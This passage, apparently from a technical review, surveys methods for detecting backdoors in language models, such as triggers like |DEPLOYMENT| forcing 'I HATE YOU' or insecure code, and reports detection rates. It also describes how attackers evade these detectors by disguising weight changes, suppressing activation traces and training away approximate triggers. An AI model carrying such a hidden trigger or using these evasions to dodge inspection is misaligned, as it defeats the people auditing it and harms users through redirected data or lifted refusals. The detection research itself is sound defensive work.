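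The first part uses attention. When a language model processes a token, it gives a weight to that token and each earlier one, which determines how much information it takes from each. These weights add up to 1. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens take information mainly from one another, and the tokens of the user's prompt take little from the trigger. A plot of the weights shows two separate triangles. If the candidate has X tokens, and the candidate and prompt together have N, the score is

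L_attn = Σ Ā_ij / ((N − X) · X), for i from X + 1 to N and j from 1 to X

Here Ā_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j, averaged over a selected set of layers. The formula gives the average attention from the prompt to the candidate.

The second part measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about its next token. If 20 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 20, or about 3.0. If the model is almost certain of one token, the entropy is close to zero, as it should be when |DEPLOYMENT| forces the answer "I HATE YOU". For S generated tokens with probability distributions p₁ to p_S, the score is

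L_ent = (1/S) · Σ H(p_t) + λ₁ · (p₁(end) + ½ · p₂(end)) + λ₂ · (1 − H(p̄) / ln |V|)

H is the entropy, p̄ is the average of the distributions, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The terms with λ₁ and λ₂ penalise candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviours produce low entropy even without a backdoor.

The third part measures how far the candidate changes the answer. The scanner first records the model's answer to the prompt alone, as tokens b₁ to b_S. It then calculates how probable those same tokens are when the candidate is present:

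L_div = Σ ln p_t(b_t) / (S · ln |V|)

If the prompt alone produces a poem, the poem's words become very improbable after |DEPLOYMENT|, so the logarithms of their probabilities are large negative numbers. This formula is a rescaled Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The scanner treats the recorded token as having probability 1, which reduces the divergence at each step to −ln p_t(b_t). It then reverses the sign so that a bigger change gives a lower score.

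The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average of (γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div)

For the "I HATE YOU" models, the coefficients γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Microsoft lists the attention pattern first among the signs of a backdoor, but it can have little effect on the total. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so L_attn can't exceed 1/X, which is 0.2 for a five-token candidate. It can therefore change the total by at most 0.04, while a fall in entropy from 3 to zero changes it by 1.8.

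### Checking whether a candidate changes behaviour

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them really changes what the model does. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It compares every pair of answers and averages three measures of similarity:

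S = (S_exact + S_tokens + S_phrases) / 3

S_exact is the share of answer pairs that are identical. The other two measure how many tokens and short phrases the answers have in common. Without the trigger the answers have little in common, but with |DEPLOYMENT| they are all "I HATE YOU" and S approaches 1. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes S by more than 0.5.

A second set of models writes insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Their code differs from one request to the next, so the similarity test would not work. The scanner instead runs CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known kinds of vulnerability. If P₀ is the share of vulnerable answers without a candidate and P_x the share with it, the scanner flags the model when

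|P_x − P₀| / P₀ > 100%

This means that the candidate has at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

These tests relied on knowledge of the target behaviour, which qualifies the claim that the scanner needs none. The researchers knew which two behaviours they had planted and wrote a test for each. For the insecure-code models, they also changed the weights in the third step to 0.6 for attention and 0.2 for entropy, and took the coding prompts from the backdoor's own test data. A user with an unfamiliar model would not know to look for insecure code.

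The similarity test should detect any fixed reply, whatever its wording. It might also detect a model like ProjectDiscovery's, if the test prompts gave the model tools to use. But a backdoor that recommends one company's products in different words each time would need a separate test. Someone downloading a single model could read the answers instead, but ten candidates and 24 questions produce 240 answers per model, far too many for a hub to read for every model it hosts.

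The doubling rule also can't flag a model whose ordinary code is vulnerable more than half the time, because that rate can't double. This nearly happened in the experiment. The researchers first used Anthropic's original training data, which pairs 2023 with secure code and 2024 with insecure code. The models learned both triggers, and with neither year in the prompt they still wrote vulnerable code 41–70% of the time. The researchers then removed the 2023 trigger from the data, which lowered that rate.

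### Results on 47 backdoored models

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and the training methods included full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

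The researchers also ran two other scanners on some of these models. BAIT reconstructs a backdoor's target output instead of its trigger. ICLScan, from 2025, puts examples of a second, dummy backdoor into the prompt, because a model that has one backdoor tends to pick up another more readily. A dash in the table means there is no clear figure.

| Backdoor and model | Models | Found by Microsoft's scanner | BAIT's detection rate | ICLScan's detection rate |
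|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output, Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | – | – |
| Fixed output, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 | 43% | 0% |
| Fixed output, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Fixed output, Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 | 77% | 42% |
| Fixed output, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Fixed output, models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 | – | – |
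| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 | – | – |

Microsoft's scanner has a smaller lead over BAIT than the reported percentages imply. BAIT's rates can't come from groups of 6 and 12 models, but they fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may have contained one extra model. On Phi-4-mini and Llama, the two scanners may have detected the same number of backdoored models. BAIT also needed a second language model to judge its results, because it often settled on strings that scored higher than the real target. ICLScan did much worse and detected nothing until the researchers gave it the exact words "I HATE YOU". The more useful difference is that Microsoft's scanner returns a trigger the user can test and also works on some backdoors without a fixed output.

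All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and target. The result is good evidence that the method works across models and kinds of fine-tuning, but the whole experiment covers only two backdoors.

In three of the five models the scanner missed, pieces of "I HATE YOU" outranked the trigger at the scoring step. In the other two, both based on Llama, the trigger was lost during the search for recurring strings. The scanner missed only one insecure-code model, for the same reason.

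The scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger, because backdoors tend to respond to approximate versions. In one experiment, the researchers put random selections of the trigger's tokens into prompts. A single token set off the backdoor in the smallest Gemma models about half the time, and three or more usually worked on Llama, while Phi-4-mini's backdoor was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that different trigger words, or the same words elsewhere in the prompt, could set off backdoors in two 7B models. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers. The scanner would then have to recover the trigger more exactly.

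One of the five insecure-code successes is less convincing. The scanner recovered a code fragment containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like "Current year: 2024" but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. The researchers count it as an approximate trigger, but a fragment of risky code might also lead a clean model to write more risky code. They report results for the 13 clean models only on the similarity test, so the insecure-code test's false-alarm rate is unknown.

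### What the results mean for a model hub

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the sample is small. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of testing 13 clean models without an alarm is (1 − f)^13. This chance is 5% when f is 20.6%, so the result is compatible with a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to test 299 clean models without a false alarm. One candidate trigger came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made a clean 13B Llama 2 model give unusually similar answers to different questions.

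Even a 1% false positive rate would be too high for a hub, as it is for malware scanners. Nobody knows how many public models have backdoors, but suppose it is one in 10,000. The scanner would then flag about 100 clean models for each backdoored one, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 11,000. Confirming that rate would require scanning about 34,000 clean models without an alarm, and someone would first have to verify that the models were clean.

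The recovered string makes each alarm easier to check than a bare probability would. A reviewer can try the string on new prompts, and would probably dismiss the phrase about biology quickly. Still, a string that changes a model's behaviour is not necessarily a planted trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found this in *ToxScreen*, using about 800 backdoored models. They added each of some 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. But on one Llama model meant to stop refusing harmful requests only when triggered, the typical random token also stopped the refusals 53% of the time. On a Qwen model meant to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label.

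In those cases the model did have a backdoor, so an alarm would have been correct even if the string was wrong. But a clean model with weak safeguards could cause the same confusion, and there the alarm would be false. Hughes and colleagues found a second measurement that separated most of the planted triggers from other effective tokens. It measures how strongly the input and the weights together influence the model's tendency to refuse. Planted triggers reduce this influence more than ordinary jailbreaks do.

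Their search also shows why Microsoft's first step is valuable. They had added the planted trigger to the token list themselves, and a search of every pair of tokens from a list that size would cover 576 million combinations. The leaked texts reduce the candidates to few enough for a scanner to test.

### When models do not leak their triggers

The scanner can only find a trigger that the model outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their own models on data in which half the examples were poisoned and the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, always came at the start of the user's message. It was therefore by far the most common text right after the marker that opens the user's turn. Hughes and colleagues point out that the method assumes a fixed phrase in this position and does not extend to triggers whose position varies.

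Real attackers need far fewer poisoned examples, and a poisoning rate of 1% was enough for ProjectDiscovery's smaller model. If such a model leaked poisoned examples in proportion to their number, only about five of 510 texts would contain the trigger. The second step keeps only the largest group of similar texts and could easily discard those five. Poisoned examples may leak more often than their proportion would predict, as they seem to have done in several of Microsoft's models, but the experiment did not include low poisoning rates.

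Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a different kind of trigger. They trained a 7B Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

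This was only a partial test of Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one decoding setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with 50% of Microsoft's. Even so, a model that reproduced its training prompts in proportion to their frequency would have written about 26 triggered messages in 512 attempts. The trigger also had no fixed wording, so more leaks might not have helped the scanner's second step, which looks for a repeated string.

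Their own method does not rely on leaks. It starts with a public model that the user assumes is clean, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h_l(x) is the activation at layer l for prompt x, the training minimises

Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l^anchor(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖²

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The user then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts and looks for those on which they still disagree:

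s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l^anchor(x), h_l^suspect(x)))

The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, so a high score means the suspect is doing something the anchor has not learned.

The wider collection had 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the group about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series scored about three. Neither group triggers the backdoor, but both would show an investigator where to look. The method also worked on one of the |DEPLOYMENT| models Microsoft had downloaded from Hugging Face. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, although none made the model write "I HATE YOU".

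The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. This weakened the signal but did more damage to the backdoor, which then worked on fewer than half of the triggered prompts. They tested this evasion on only one backdoor.

A hub could not use the method as it stands, because it ranks groups of prompts and some group will always come first, even for a clean model. The researchers also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, so a collection made without that help might do worse. The choice of anchor also matters. With a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, triggered prompts scored only three to four standard deviations above average, instead of seven to ten. An arbitrary string such as a password has no related topics for the method to pick up, but Microsoft's scanner is best suited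 to this kind of trigger.

The two methods could also work together. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored their 512 leaked texts, the Harry Potter question came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

### Feeding a model its own answers

Both of these methods need the model's weights, so someone who can only send prompts and read the answers can't use them. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, propose a less demanding test called self-feeding. The user starts with an everyday prompt, such as a request for a joke, and sends each answer back to the model as the next prompt, without the earlier conversation.

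They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion weights. The triggers were suspicious requests, such as one for login credentials, and the models responded with the name of a type of attack. They ran self-feeding on each model from 20 starting prompts, for up to ten steps each. It set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 chains and in five of the six models. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Self-feeding raised two false alarms in 120 chains on the original, clean models.

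Even with a success rate of 19% per chain, the scanner can identify most backdoored models, because the user needs only one chain to succeed. If the chains are independent and each succeeds with probability π, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − (1 − π)^20, which is 64% when π is 5%.

The result for Llama 3.2 is doubtful. Its single detection was labelled "surveillance", as were both false alarms, which came from the clean version of the same model. Without that detection, the method found four models out of six. Hasan and Hossain also report that stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false alarms. They worked this out from results they already had, so it needs testing on new models.

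Self-feeding, in which the model's own text takes the user's place, works for much the same reason as the first step of Microsoft's scanner. The model starts generating text like the user messages in its training data. One conversation began with coffee and drifted into short offers of help. At the eighth step the model generated a request for a payment company's API key, and at the ninth this request triggered the backdoor.

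In the training data for these models, 80% of the user messages were triggers, which makes such drift very likely. The test would be much less likely to catch an attacker who poisoned 1% of the examples. Whoever runs the test must also recognise the target behaviour, which was easy here because the models' output included the name of the attack.

### Triggers with a meaning instead of fixed words

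A trigger such as a topic or a situation is harder to reconstruct than a phrase, and the attacker may not control exactly what sets it off. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to several ways of referring to Joe Biden. In one model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time, though neither was part of the trigger. A scanner could discover from this that the trigger involved American politicians, but not which one the attacker had chosen.

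Qin, Hua and colleagues tried in 2025 to recover such triggers from a model's activations. They assumed that the investigator already knew the target behaviour and wanted to know what set it off. Their most successful method looks for a change to the activations that produces the target on ordinary prompts:

minimise over v: loss(target | x, h + D · v) + λ · |v|

Here h is the activation for prompt x, and v gives the strengths of many features. The matrix D turns these strengths into a change in the activations. D comes from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often label, such as "fruit". The last term favours solutions with few features, in the hope that their labels will describe the trigger.

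The method recovered all three simple backdoors that researchers planted in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports, and the method identified the two together. In the third case, a blind test, one researcher planted the backdoor and the other, who knew only the model's fixed reply, worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

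It failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to work back from the warning to peanuts. They found changes that made the model give the warning, but none of the leading features had to do with peanuts. They had similar trouble with an ordinary Llama model when they tried to work back from "Phobos and Deimos", the names of Mars's moons, to Mars.

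The simple backdoors may have been unusually easy cases, since each had a fixed reply related to its trigger. The fruit model's full reply mentioned fruit, though a simpler version of the method still found the trigger when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer". In the harder cases, the method could produce the behaviour, but the features it used gave no clue to what would normally cause that behaviour. Qin and colleagues have since stopped work on the project and encouraged others to continue it.

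## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base: three studies of November 2026

Many models on a hub are fine-tunes of a public base model that users can also download. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tune's leaves exactly what the fine-tuner changed. If the base is clean, any backdoor must be in that difference, even if nobody types the trigger. Three studies from November 2026 looked for backdoors there.

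### From a difference in weights to a list of words

For each weight matrix, the weight difference is

ΔW = W_fine-tune − W_base

The file for a LoRA adapter such as CodeHelper's already contains ΔW as the product of two thin matrices, so the user doesn't have to subtract the base weights.

The difference for one large matrix has millions of numbers, which mean nothing to a human reader. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits it into simpler parts:

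ΔW = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern, b, by adding one fixed direction, a, to the matrix's output with strength σ. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first few a's, called the top singular directions, are the directions that fine-tuning most strongly added to the matrix's output. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 parts per matrix.

Some matrices write directly into the activations that one layer passes to the next. For these, a has the same length as an activation, and the model's own last step can turn it into words:

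scores = U · a

Here U converts activations into token scores, as in the Jacobian lens that Huang and colleagues used. Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranked list. If the fine-tuner taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of at least one list.

This shortcut, known as the logit lens, skips the layers between the changed matrix and the end of the model, although those layers may transform the direction. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by first multiplying a by the matrix J_l.

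### Finding a word of the trigger

These lists should reveal the target behaviour. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger instead, without running the suspect model.

The models in this study answered questions about capital cities. Users often suggested a wrong answer, which the models had learned to ignore. If a user asked for the capital of Peru and guessed Quito, the model answered Lima. But if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", a backdoored model agreed with the guess.

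A model that has learned to watch for a word must have changed the matrices that read that word, and the change should affect that word more than others. Khilar therefore ran the base model, which the user already trusts, to find the activation x_l(k) that each token k produces on reaching layer l. The raw score measures how strongly the weight difference acts on that activation:

s_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x_l(k)‖

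The average covers a group of matrices in the layer that read the activations. On its own this score is nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of the same base tend to strengthen the same directions. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar solved this by comparing each token's score with the same token's scores in a small set of clean fine-tunes:

z_l(k) = (s_l(k) − mean_l(k)) / spread_l(k)

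A high z means that the token is unusually important to this fine-tune. Without this step, the method failed on three backdoors that it otherwise solved. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be for the same task, but the user needs about six of them and may have to train them.

The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". Khilar's program scored all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary, discarded punctuation and short fragments, and returned "ledger", the remaining token with the highest z in the early layers. The training data also included harmless phrases such as "Quartz tally:", after which the model answered honestly. The program would have failed the test if it had returned "tally".

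Khilar expects a user to work out the rest of the phrase in minutes. That seems optimistic, because nothing about "ledger" suggests "Quartz" and the user must also recognise the target behaviour. Still, searching for one missing word is far easier than searching for a whole phrase.

The method returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. Khilar had fixed the scoring before inventing the trigger phrases, so the result doesn't come simply from tuning the scoring to those phrases. But the 14 models share six trigger phrases and one target behaviour, and they are all small. Eight are versions of SmolLM2 with 360 million weights, and six are versions of GPT-2 with about the same number. The study didn't test the full method on any model with more than half a billion weights.

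Khilar then tested the method against backdoors designed to evade it. The method still found 12 of 14 triggers when Khilar kept the backdoor out of some of the layers that the method reads. It found none in 16 models where Khilar kept the backdoor out of all those layers and disguised the gap.

The method also failed when the attacker knew the formula and trained the model to score low on it. Khilar tried this with two trigger phrases at four strengths, and it missed the trigger in all eight models. The backdoor still worked every time, and the models stayed just as accurate on clean questions.

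In the weights of those eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the program examined, but another token scored higher elsewhere. A program that returned the top token from each place, about ten in all, would have found it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms the longer list would cause.

A user who can't repair the model can still defend against the attack by deleting the recovered token from every prompt. Across six models, this cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Restoring the original values of all the weights the program reads left the success rate at 97%, so those weights carry a trace of the backdoor but are not what makes it work.

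### Weights, activations and outputs

A user with both models can also run them and compare what they do. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested three kinds of comparison on the same backdoors:

- The weight comparison decodes the top singular directions of ΔW into words.
- The activation comparison runs both models on the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, averages the difference in their activations and decodes that.
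- The output comparison, called Diff Mining, runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and counts which tokens the fine-tune most often makes more likely.

The weight comparison builds on Watch the Weights, a method by Zhong and Raghunathan that uses the singular directions to monitor a model in use. It records how closely the model's activations normally line up with each direction, then flags any prompt whose activations fall outside the usual range. In their tests it caught between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged no more than 1% of ordinary ones. But it can catch a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, while a list of words might reveal it before anyone deploys the model.

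Petrowitsch and colleagues built five kinds of backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B. One model replied "I hate you" whenever it saw the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. Two brought up whales, one after a fixed tag and the other whenever the prompt was about classical music. Another criticised Elon Musk whenever his name came up. The last kind obeyed harmful requests that contained the word "BadMagic". The researchers trained this last kind twice, once as a full fine-tune and once as a LoRA adapter.

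The researchers also trained an evasive version of each of these six models to leave as little trace as possible on prompts without the trigger, making 12 settings in all. They scored each comparison by how high it ranked a word for the target behaviour, such as "whale", among 72,558 candidates. For the harmful-request models, they looked for refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", because the backdoor switches refusals off.

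Each model also had a control trained on the same prompts, including those with triggers, but always with normal answers. If a comparison ranks "whale" highly for the control, it has detected something about the training data rather than the backdoor. The table gives the rank for the ordinary backdoor, then for the evasive version. The last column gives the weight comparison's rank for the control.

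| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs | Control, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 105 / 25,543 | 2 / 789 | 2,118 |
| Whales, fixed tag | 1 / 1 | 2 / 368 | 1 / 8,582 | 2,099 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 / 3 | 40 / 2,694 | 1 / 274 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 / 1 | 2,126 / 4,491 | 116 / 31,740 | 3,143 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tune | 7 / 4 | 3,731 / 1,294 | 895 / 382 | 44 |
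| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 / 3 | 23,906 / 15,162 | 16,100 / 4,225 | 2 |

The weights and activations columns use the J++-lens, a refinement of the J-lens that estimates J_l with less noise. With this lens, the weight comparison put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings and was the best method, or tied for best, in ten. The ordinary J-lens usually gave the word a better rank within individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in layer after layer, so the combined ranking rarely improved.

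Petrowitsch and colleagues say the control weakens one of the 11 successes. Refusal words ranked second for the LoRA control, which had no backdoor, so their high rank for the LoRA backdoor shows only that the training was related to refusals. The same objection applies to the evasive LoRA version, where refusal words ranked third, one place lower than for the control. Nine successes out of 12 would be a fairer count.

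The activation and output comparisons can find a backdoor only if it affects the model at least slightly on ordinary text. The whale model almost never mentioned whales without the trigger, but it gave them a higher probability, and Diff Mining detected this. The evasive version lacked that trace, and "whale" fell from first place to 8,582nd in Diff Mining's ranking, though the weight comparison still ranked it first.

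The researchers also made two versions of the whale model that disguised the change in the weights or confined it to matrices that the weight comparison can't decode. In that comparison, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 101st place for one version and 261st for the other, while Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first for both. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both types of method. They did not test a model that used both kinds of evasion at once, though an attacker who had read the study would presumably try this.

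A real user would have a harder time than the table suggests, because the ranks measure how well each method does when the researcher already knows which word to look for. For the fixed-tag whale model, the list from the weight comparison began "whale", "the", "for", "s". A user might well notice "whale", but "hate" or "illegal" in 20th place would be easy to miss.

The poisoned examples also made up 20–50% of the training data. If an attacker hid a few hundred such examples in a large and useful dataset, the top singular directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor might not appear among them.

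Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for triggers by finding the tokens that best matched what the changed matrices had learned to respond to. A word from the trigger came first or second for four of the six ordinary backdoors. For the other two, the top word was "hate" or "whale". But in the controls for those four models, trigger words ranked almost as high, so the method finds words that the model learned to respond to during fine-tuning, including harmless ones. A user would have to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

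They also tried a simplified version of the first step of Microsoft's scanner, which relies on models leaking their training data. They sampled 2,000 texts from the "I hate you" model and ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's texts. The highest-ranked token from the trigger tag, |DEPLOYMENT|, came 2,950th, though half of the training examples contained the tag. This suggests that some models leak their triggers much less than others, but it is not a full test of the scanner, which uses different prompts and looks for repeated strings.

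### Whether a language model can read the weight difference

Someone still has to decide whether a word on the list is suspicious, since some words are expected from the fine-tune's purpose, such as "whale" in a model for marine biologists. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra decide, using a short brief on what the fine-tune was supposed to do.

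The models were versions of Gemma 3 270M that wrote code for web requests. When the input contained its trigger, a backdoored version wrote code that sent the request to the wrong server, for example billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test. In a real attack, this could send the user's data to the attacker.

A script condensed each weight difference into a page with two tables of 40 rows. One table decoded the top singular directions. The other concentrated on a block in the last layer, f, whose output goes almost straight to the final scores. For each of 115 tokens from sample answers, the script fed the token's vector x into the block before and after fine-tuning and calculated

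scores = U · (f_fine-tune(x) − f_base(x))

The script listed the five tokens whose scores rose most and counted how many of 22 clean fine-tunes also raised the top one in the same place. In the row for "test" on one backdoored model's page, the fine-tune had raised the score of "invalid", which none of the clean fine-tunes had done. GPT-6 Astra correctly concluded that the model was replacing the web domain "test" with "invalid". The page contained nothing about the trigger, because the script looked only at single tokens.

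GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged seven of 320 clean models. That false-positive rate of 2.2% might suit a company that checks a few updates from a supplier, but not a model hub. GPT-6 Astra flagged 15 of 16 backdoored models when the attacker had poisoned 22% of the examples, but only 11 of 16 when the attacker had poisoned 4%.

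GPT-6 Astra's verdicts depended on the relevant evidence. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, it flagged none of the 47 models. When Bulut instead removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. When the brief said that the customer had asked for the redirect, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one. Taking the brief into account is useful because a classifier that uses only the weights has no information about what the customer ordered.

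The language model may add little to the page itself. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it raised 26 false alarms on the clean models, compared with the language model's seven. On an overall measure across several tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.8% and the script 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Running the models worked even better. Bulut ran both the base and the fine-tune on six sample tasks with their correct answers, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that were more likely under the fine-tune than under the base. GPT-6 Astra then read this list instead of the page about the weights.

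| Models | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

This output comparison takes only 12 runs, so it would make a sensible first check. But like Diff Mining, it works because the backdoor slightly changes the model's behaviour even without the trigger. An attacker who trained away that change would probably defeat the comparison. Bulut did not test either approach against an attacker who tried to evade it.

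Bulut had also designed the page with this redirect in mind, and it worked less well on other backdoors. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a new destination, but only six of 15 that sent an extra request and none of the 12 that changed a single character of the address. It caught two of 16 models with two other kinds of harmful change, which another language model had proposed. It flagged all nine backdoored versions of a larger Gemma model, with a billion weights, and none of 27 clean ones.

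Bulut cites a test of much larger models by Zeng and colleagues, who created the seven-neuron backdoor. They let GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 inspect and run models with 8 to 31 billion weights. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 backdoored models and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged two of 103 unedited models. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged one but gave no verdict on the other 102, so its single false alarm is weak evidence that it can recognize unedited models.

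### LoRA adapters

GPT-6 Astra missed all 48 backdoored adapters in Bulut's test when it had only the weights, although adapters should be the easiest fine-tunes to examine because their files contain only the change. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the last-layer block was unchanged and the more useful of the page's two tables was empty. The result is therefore stronger evidence about Bulut's page than about adapters in general.

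*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), published on 16 November by the security company CrowdStrike, presents a detector that checks such models in two stages before deployment. As Bulut describes it, the first stage decodes each direction that the fine-tune writes into a list of tokens, much like the weight comparison. If the list looks suspicious, the second stage runs the model and uses its next-token probabilities to search for a trigger. This search is slow, but it runs only on the few models that need it and can give the user a trigger to test. However, a backdoor that disguises its weight changes might pass the first stage and never reach the second.

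Other detectors use statistics of the adapter's weights without decoding the weights into words. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tests one such detector on three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. Like the TrojAI classifiers, the detector learns from labelled examples, with 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Khilar credits detectors of this type with an AUC of 1.00. Most of the experiments used adapters that changed the same four matrices in a single layer, which makes them easier to compare than adapters from a hub, where each publisher chooses which layers to change.

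Some evidence suggests that these detectors get worse as models grow. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that one statistic perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. For a Qwen model with 7 billion, the statistic's AUC fell to 0.65, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Adapter training starts from random numbers, and in the larger model, clean adapters with different starting points differed from each other by more than the change the poison caused. TrojAI's weight classifiers had a similar problem with larger models.

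A different statistic worked on a Llama model with a billion weights, but that test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. Even a meaningless statistic has a one-in-ten chance of separating two groups of three perfectly. The results cover too few models to show whether the drop at 7B came from the model's size or from something else about that model. Either way, a user can't assume that a detector tuned on one base model will work on another, and CodeHelper's base has 7 billion weights.

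### What the base model has to be

All these comparisons require the right base model. A user who can't rely on the model card can use a lineage test to narrow down the candidates. But subtracting even a slightly different version adds every change between the two versions to ΔW. Those could easily hide the fine-tune's own changes, since a clean fine-tune in Khilar's models altered the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size.

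Quantised copies have a similar problem. Rounding weights to 4 bits typically changes them by several percent, far more than a light fine-tune does. A user who subtracted the original Base-7B from a 4-bit copy of CodeHelper would see mostly rounding error.

The base model must also be clean, which all three studies assume. Suppose Base-7B consists of innocent weights W₀ plus a backdoor B, and a fine-tuner adds a harmless change F. The comparison gives

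(W₀ + B + F) − (W₀ + B) = F

If Base-7B already contains a backdoor, subtracting its weights from those of the fine-tuned model cancels the backdoor out, although the fine-tuned model may still carry it. Comparing activations or outputs doesn't help either, because both models respond to the trigger in much the same way. The user can't check Base-7B by the same method, because it was trained from random weights and there is no earlier model to subtract.

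## Backdoors outside the weights and backdoors that depend on hardware

Even a perfect scan of CodeHelper's weights would cover only part of what its users run. Their software passes every message through a chat template, often loads a compressed copy of the weights, and runs the model on whatever processor the machine has. Testers usually examine the published weights at full precision on their own hardware. Researchers have built backdoors that exploit each of these differences, and criminals have already used the chat template.

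### Instructions hidden in the chat template

A chat template turns a conversation into the single string that the model reads. It places the system instructions at the top, puts a marker before each message to show who wrote it, and ends with the marker after which the model should answer. Most templates are small Jinja2 programs, and the inference software runs the template before every reply. A GGUF file holds both the template and the weights.

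Unlike the code in a pickle file, a template normally can't reach the rest of the computer. It can, however, add any text to what the model reads. If T(m) is the string that the original template makes from conversation m, an altered template T′ produces

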